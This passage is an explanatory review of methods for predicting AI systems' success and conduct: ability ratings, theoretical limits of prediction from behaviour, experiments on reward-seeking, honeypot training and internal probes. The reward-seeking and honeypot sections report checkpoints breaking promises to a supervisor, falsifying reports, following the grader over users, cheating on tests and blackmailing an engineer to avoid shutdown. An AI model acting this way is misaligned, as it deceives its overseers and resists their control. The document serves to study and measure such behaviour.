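On familiar tasks, the ratings and the fine-tuned language model separate successes from failures equally well. The ratings lead by 0.02 on new tasks and by more than 0.05 on new benchmarks, where their probabilities are also much better calibrated. The embedding fails on new benchmarks. For GPT-4o it scores 0.40, which means that when it compares a question GPT-4o gets right with one it gets wrong, it more often gives the higher chance of success to the wrong one. This is probably because certain words reveal which benchmark a question comes from, which helps with other questions from that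 benchmark but is a spurious cue elsewhere.

The ratings lose accuracy too, mainly for systems that reason before answering. Their predictive score for o1 falls from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks, while for GPT-4o it falls from 0.88 to 0.83. Zhou and colleagues attribute the loss to the 20 benchmarks, which cover only some combinations of demands and contain few questions hard enough for the strongest systems to fail.

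### Fewer inputs or better ones

The two random forests use the same learning method, so the gap between 0.480 and 0.747 comes from their inputs. But the ratings are fewer than the numbers in the embedding and also more relevant to the task, and we can't tell from that comparison which difference matters. Zhou and colleagues also trained predictors on subsets of the ratings, and one on all 19 with a simpler method.

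| Predictor | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks | Calibration error, new benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest, 11 broader ratings | 0.825 | 0.797 | 0.745 | 0.042 |
| Random forest, 6 most important ratings | 0.811 | 0.784 | 0.742 | 0.056 |
| Random forest, 3 ratings (unusual, long, hard to guess) | 0.742 | 0.701 | 0.644 | 0.089 |
| Logistic regression, 19 ratings | 0.801 | 0.781 | 0.710 | 0.059 |

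The advantage seems to come more from what the inputs measure than from how few there are, because removing more of them does not help. Six ratings do nearly as well as 19 on new benchmarks but are less well calibrated, and three do much worse. The result for six ratings is slightly inflated because Zhou and colleagues chose them by their importance in predictors trained on all 20 benchmarks, including those they later held out. A more direct test would be to compress the embedding to 19 numbers and check whether it still failed.

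A list of 19 numbers is also less simple than it looks, because a large language model has to read every question and apply a guide based on long-standing research into human abilities. The useful restriction comes from outside the training data, as it does when prospect theory is applied to new lotteries.

On new benchmarks, logistic regression did almost as well as the random forest for the nine systems that don't reason at length before answering (a simple average of 0.762 against 0.768), and its probabilities were slightly better calibrated. For the six reasoning systems, it did clearly worse (0.646 against 0.702), and its calibration error was more than twice the random forest's.

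One weakness of logistic regression is that it adds up the demands, so a low demand in one area can make up for an impossible one in another. Zhou and colleagues tested a formula that illustrates the problem. They define a system's ability as the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. For each demand d and the matching ability a, the formula computes a chance of success, 1/(1 + exp(d − a)), then averages the chances. Suppose a system has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a task has demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The four chances are 73%, 12%, 95% and 88%. Their ordinary average is 67%, which suggests success although the task demands far more of the second ability than the system has. The geometric mean is 52%, and multiplying the chances gives 7%. On the real data, a compromise between the ordinary and the geometric mean worked best. It scored 0.757, well below the trained forest's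 0.839 on familiar tasks.

The ratings are also useful when an analyst can afford to run a few questions from the new benchmark. Bean, Seedat and colleagues (2025), in *Scales++*, used 16 of them to pick a small, varied sample of questions. They then combined two estimates of the full score: a weighted average of the results on the sample, and a prediction for the remaining questions from curves fitted to those results. With b the bias of the curves' estimate and v the variance of the sample average, the sample average gets a weight of

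b²/(b² + v).

This has the same form as the best fraction of a fitted slope in the earlier Theta method calculation. The curves count for less when they seem more biased. Bean and colleagues used 0.25% of the questions in a collection of six benchmarks to predict full scores, with an average error of 3.2%.

### One record, two world models

An AI system's answer to a question can be checked against the right answer. Its conduct is harder to predict because the situations that matter most may be ones where nobody has observed it. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) worked out how much an observer could predict in principle.

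Suppose an AI system always chooses the decision rated best by its world model, which is its internal account of how its decisions lead to outcomes. Suppose also that this world model is exactly right about the effects of every decision in the training environment, and that an observer has unlimited data on the system's decisions and their results. Even then, two world models can fit all the data and lead to opposite decisions once something changes.

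In their example, an AI system chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1, and tries to get as many patients as possible to recover. Recovery also depends on blood pressure, which is also either 0 or 1. There are five equally common types of patient, but nobody can see which type a patient is. Then another drug holds everyone's blood pressure at 1. The table shows which treatments work for each type of patient under two possible world models, A and B.

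| Patient type | Usual blood pressure | Works in training | Works at level 1, by A | Works at level 1, by B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Treatment 1 | Treatment 1 | Treatment 1 |
| 2 | 0 | Treatment 1 | Neither | Treatment 0 |
| 3 | 0 | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 | Treatment 0 |
| 4 | 1 | Both | Both | Both |
| 5 | 0 | Neither | Treatment 1 | Treatment 0 |
| Recovery rate, treatment 0 | | 40% | 20% | 80% |
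| Recovery rate, treatment 1 | | 60% | 80% | 40% |

World models A and B predict the same results in training, and both recommend treatment 1. After the change, A still recommends treatment 1, but B recommends treatment 0. More data from the training environment can't distinguish them. AIC can distinguish them only by their number of parameters, and the system doesn't necessarily have the model with fewer.

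Patients of types 1 and 4, who make up 40% of the population, already have blood pressure at level 1, so A and B must agree about them. Treatment 1 works for all of these patients and treatment 0 for half, which gives treatment 1 a lead of 20 percentage points in the population as a whole. Nobody has observed the other 60% at level 1. They could shift the lead by up to 60 points in either direction, so the observer knows only that it lies between −40 and +80 points.

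The observer can rule out treatment 0 only if treatment 1's lead among patients already at level 1, counted as a share of all patients, is larger than the share of patients never observed at that level. If treatment 1 works for all patients at level 1 and treatment 0 works for half of them, more than two-thirds of the training patients must have been at level 1 from the start. Bellot and colleagues prove a general version of this condition and show that no weaker one is enough. Importance weighting fails for the same reason when the new range contains no old data.

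### What extra assumptions buy

An observer can narrow the range by knowing more about the system or the change. Data from several environments help, provided the system's world model is right in all of them. A causal assumption can help even more. If the observer knows that no hidden factor affects both blood pressure and recovery in the system's world model, then the system will expect patients whose blood pressure the drug has fixed at level 1 to recover at the same rate as those who already had that level, which is 100% with treatment 1 and 50% with treatment 0. This makes the prediction certain, but the observer can't confirm the assumption by watching the system in training. Bellot and colleagues make a weaker assumption, that a variable the observer can measure accounts for the link between blood pressure and recovery.

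Weaker assumptions widen the range. The table gives each treatment's lowest possible lead over the other, in percentage points. An observer can rule out a treatment only if the other's lowest possible lead is above zero.

| What the observer assumes | Lowest lead of treatment 1 | Lowest lead of treatment 0 |
|---|---|---|
| The world model is exactly right in training | −40 | −80 |
| Its probabilities may be off by up to 0.1 in total | −55 | −88 |
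| The system pursues its own measure of health, which is good for at least 90% of patients who recover | −64 | −82 |
| The system pursues a goal with no known link to recovery | −100 | −100 |

How much an observer can predict also depends on what is known about the change. Bellot and colleagues prove that if all anyone knows is that blood pressure will follow some new pattern, the observer can't rule out any decision, whatever the training data look like. Knowing how common each level of blood pressure will be among the new patients tightens the bounds, but in a version of the example with older patients, it still wasn't enough to rule out either treatment.

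These bounds cover every world model that fits the data, however contrived, and don't account for which ones training is likely to produce. A prediction may therefore still hold when its bound is pessimistic, but it needs support from something other than the record of behaviour. Experiments can sometimes provide that support.

### Does the system follow its grader or its users?

During reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores an AI system's outputs, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A system that tries to do what its users want and one that tries to do whatever the grader rewards will behave identically as long as the grader rewards what users want. They could behave very differently if the grader is flawed or absent.

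Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated these two explanations by creating a conflict. They fine-tuned two copies of a system on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, memos and academic papers. For one copy, the documents describe a grader that rewards list comprehensions, a compact way of building lists in the Python language, and users who prefer ordinary loops. For the other copy, the preferences are the other way round. The documents describe only what each party prefers and never how AI systems respond, so the copies have no behaviour to imitate. Højmark and colleagues then gave both copies the same programming tasks and calculated

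grader gap = (rate of comprehensions when the grader wants them and users don't) − (rate when users want them and the grader doesn't).

A positive gap means the system tends to follow the grader. Any effect that is equal in both copies cancels out, such as the documents making comprehensions more prominent. Busemeyer and Wang recommend this kind of test, in which the competing explanations make different predictions.

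Simpler designs have problems. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account by the same researchers, rejects stating the preferences in the prompt because capable systems may distrust what they read there. Changing only what the system has learned about the grader gives ambiguous results, since the system may infer that users want the same thing. In early trials, a system trained to please OpenAI's leadership made this kind of inference. It had learned from the documents that European law favoured comprehensions, reasoned that the leadership must support the law, and used comprehensions.

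To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of an open system, gpt-oss-120b, to please either users, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. The test identified the right party every time on short Python tasks, but on three other sets of tasks it showed the version trained to please users leaning slightly towards the grader. They attribute this to weak training of that version and to the original system's own leaning towards the grader. That is plausible, but it also means that a small grader gap is weak evidence about a system whose aims nobody knows. The method detected a large change in another version of gpt-oss-120b, which outside researchers had trained to cheat on tests. Its average gap for comprehensions was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original.

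The main experiment used four checkpoints of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of programming tasks, the grader gap grew during training, while the gaps between other pairs of parties changed much less. The growth was clear on two of the four main sets, and the evidence was mixed on the other two.

Another test replaced coding style with honesty. The system had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could complete its task only by using it. The documents described either a grader that rewards finishing the task and leaders who want honesty, or the reverse. The table shows how often each checkpoint broke its promise.

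| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

When the checkpoints believed that the grader rewards honesty, the late one broke its promise 9% of the time and the early one 24%. When they believed the opposite, the late checkpoint broke its promise more than twice as often as the early one. An evaluator who tested only the first case would have found the late checkpoint more trustworthy. Højmark and colleagues found a similar pattern in a task where the system had an incentive to falsify reports.

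These results can be used to predict how a checkpoint's behaviour will change when its beliefs about the grader change, on tasks like the ones in the study. They don't show how often systems break promises in ordinary use, because the checkpoints had no safety training, their beliefs came from invented documents, and on some tasks the checkpoints rarely recalled the documents' content.

### Training on cases that resemble the test

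A test that predicts an AI system's conduct well can stop doing so once developers train the system on similar cases. Anthropic researchers found this in *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026). They trained copies of Claude Sonnet 4 on different data and measured how often each misbehaved in three kinds of honeypot, fictional situations that tempt a model to misbehave, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown.

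| Training data | Size, in tokens | Misbehaviour in the honeypots |
|---|---|---|
| None added | | 22% |
| Similar honeypots, with good actions | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar honeypots, with good actions and reasons | 30 million | 3% |
| The same kind of data, but more | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users facing ethical dilemmas | 3 million | 1% |

In the advice data, the user faces the dilemma and the system only discusses it, whereas in the honeypots the system itself must act. Both kinds of training lowered the rate of misbehaviour on the test to about 1%, but the resulting systems behaved differently in other situations. Training on similar honeypots did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, while the small advice data set produced the best overall result on an older version of those audits.

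Kutasov and colleagues think the misbehaviour in honeypot tests came from a general gap in safety training, so a honeypot score was at first some guide to a wider problem. Training on similar cases fixed the behaviour in those cases but left much of the wider problem in place, which made the score a worse predictor of behaviour elsewhere. Developers therefore need to keep at least one kind of situation out of both training and day-to-day evaluation for a final check, just as analysts who choose a statistical model by its test score need to hold back some data.

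Evidence from released systems supports the same conclusion. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on artificial honeypots, had a blackmail rate near zero but misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations very different from those honeypots. The two systems also differ in other ways, so the training data may not fully explain the result.

Training data does not generalise just because it differs from the test. When Kutasov and colleagues left out the step in which Claude rewrote the advice to fit Anthropic's written principles, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, not much better than with no added training. Variety in the training data also seems to help. Adding descriptions of software tools to ordinary safety conversations reduced misbehaviour in the honeypots, even though the tools were useless for the users' requests. Conduct could also depend on trivial details. In one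 honeypot, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude.

### Classifiers that read internal activity

Observers can also look inside the network. As an AI system processes a text, each layer produces a long list of numbers. Researchers can train a classifier, called a probe, to predict some property of the text or of the system's behaviour from these numbers. The standard simple probe is logistic regression on all the numbers from one layer.

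A sparse autoencoder offers another way to make a probe simpler. It is a separate network that converts a layer's activity into a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. People can often give a feature a plain label, such as "mentions of living rooms". A probe that uses a handful of these features has far fewer inputs than one that reads the whole layer, so researchers hoped it would be less likely to learn coincidental patterns in the training data.

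In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether sparse probes improve classification on 113 yes-or-no tasks, mostly with Google's Gemma 2 9B. They started with five ordinary methods, including logistic regression, decision trees and small neural networks, and chose the best for each task by its score on held-out data. They then added sparse probes to the candidates. This procedure chose a sparse probe in 14 of the 113 tasks, but average performance on the final test data fell slightly. Sparse probes also did not improve average performance when there were very few training examples, which is when a good restriction should help most.

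For eight tasks, Kantamneni and colleagues changed the inputs after training by translating the texts, altering the names in them or using much harder examples. Logistic regression generally performed better than a sparse probe on the changed inputs. One task was to detect the phrase "living room" in a text. A single feature separated the two classes almost perfectly on English texts, scoring 0.99 on the same scale as the task predictors above, but its score fell to 0.64 on French translations. The feature responded to the English words and not at all to the French ones, so its label was too broad.

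Removing features didn't solve the problem. On three of the shifted tasks, Kantamneni and colleagues used another AI system to rank eight features by relevance and discard the least relevant. Going from eight features to one raised the score by 0.02 in one task and 0.05 in another, much less than the shift had cost. (For the third task, the paper reports a rise of 0.08 but concludes that all eight features were necessary, so it was probably a fall.)

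In one case the probe with the fewest inputs had an advantage. Many labels are wrong in a well-known collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical; a majority vote of three language models put the share at 25% in a sample. Kantamneni and colleagues trained probes on the original labels and scored them on the corrected ones. On the mislabelled sentences, a single feature beat a probe with 128 features, which in turn clearly beat logistic regression on the whole layer. A classifier with one input has little capacity to learn wrong labels. But all three had about the same accuracy over the full set of sentences, so the single feature must have done worse on the correctly labelled ones. When the researchers flipped labels at random in all the data sets, the sparse probe had no advantage over logistic regression on average.

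Each shifted test used only 300 examples. The tests compared logistic regression with only one sparse probe, so they don't show whether neural networks or decision trees would have performed better. All the tasks involved classifying text, and a probe that recognises a topic may not predict an AI system's conduct.

More recent work by Anthropic applies probes to conduct. Using simple linear probes, Højmark and colleagues report that Claude Fable 5 represents training environments differently depending on how easy they are to exploit for reward. They also report that altering its internal representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its reward in training. This intervention is better evidence than a probe's accuracy alone, because a probe can score well by detecting something that merely accompanies the behaviour, such as the words that identify a benchmark, and changing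 that would not change the behaviour.
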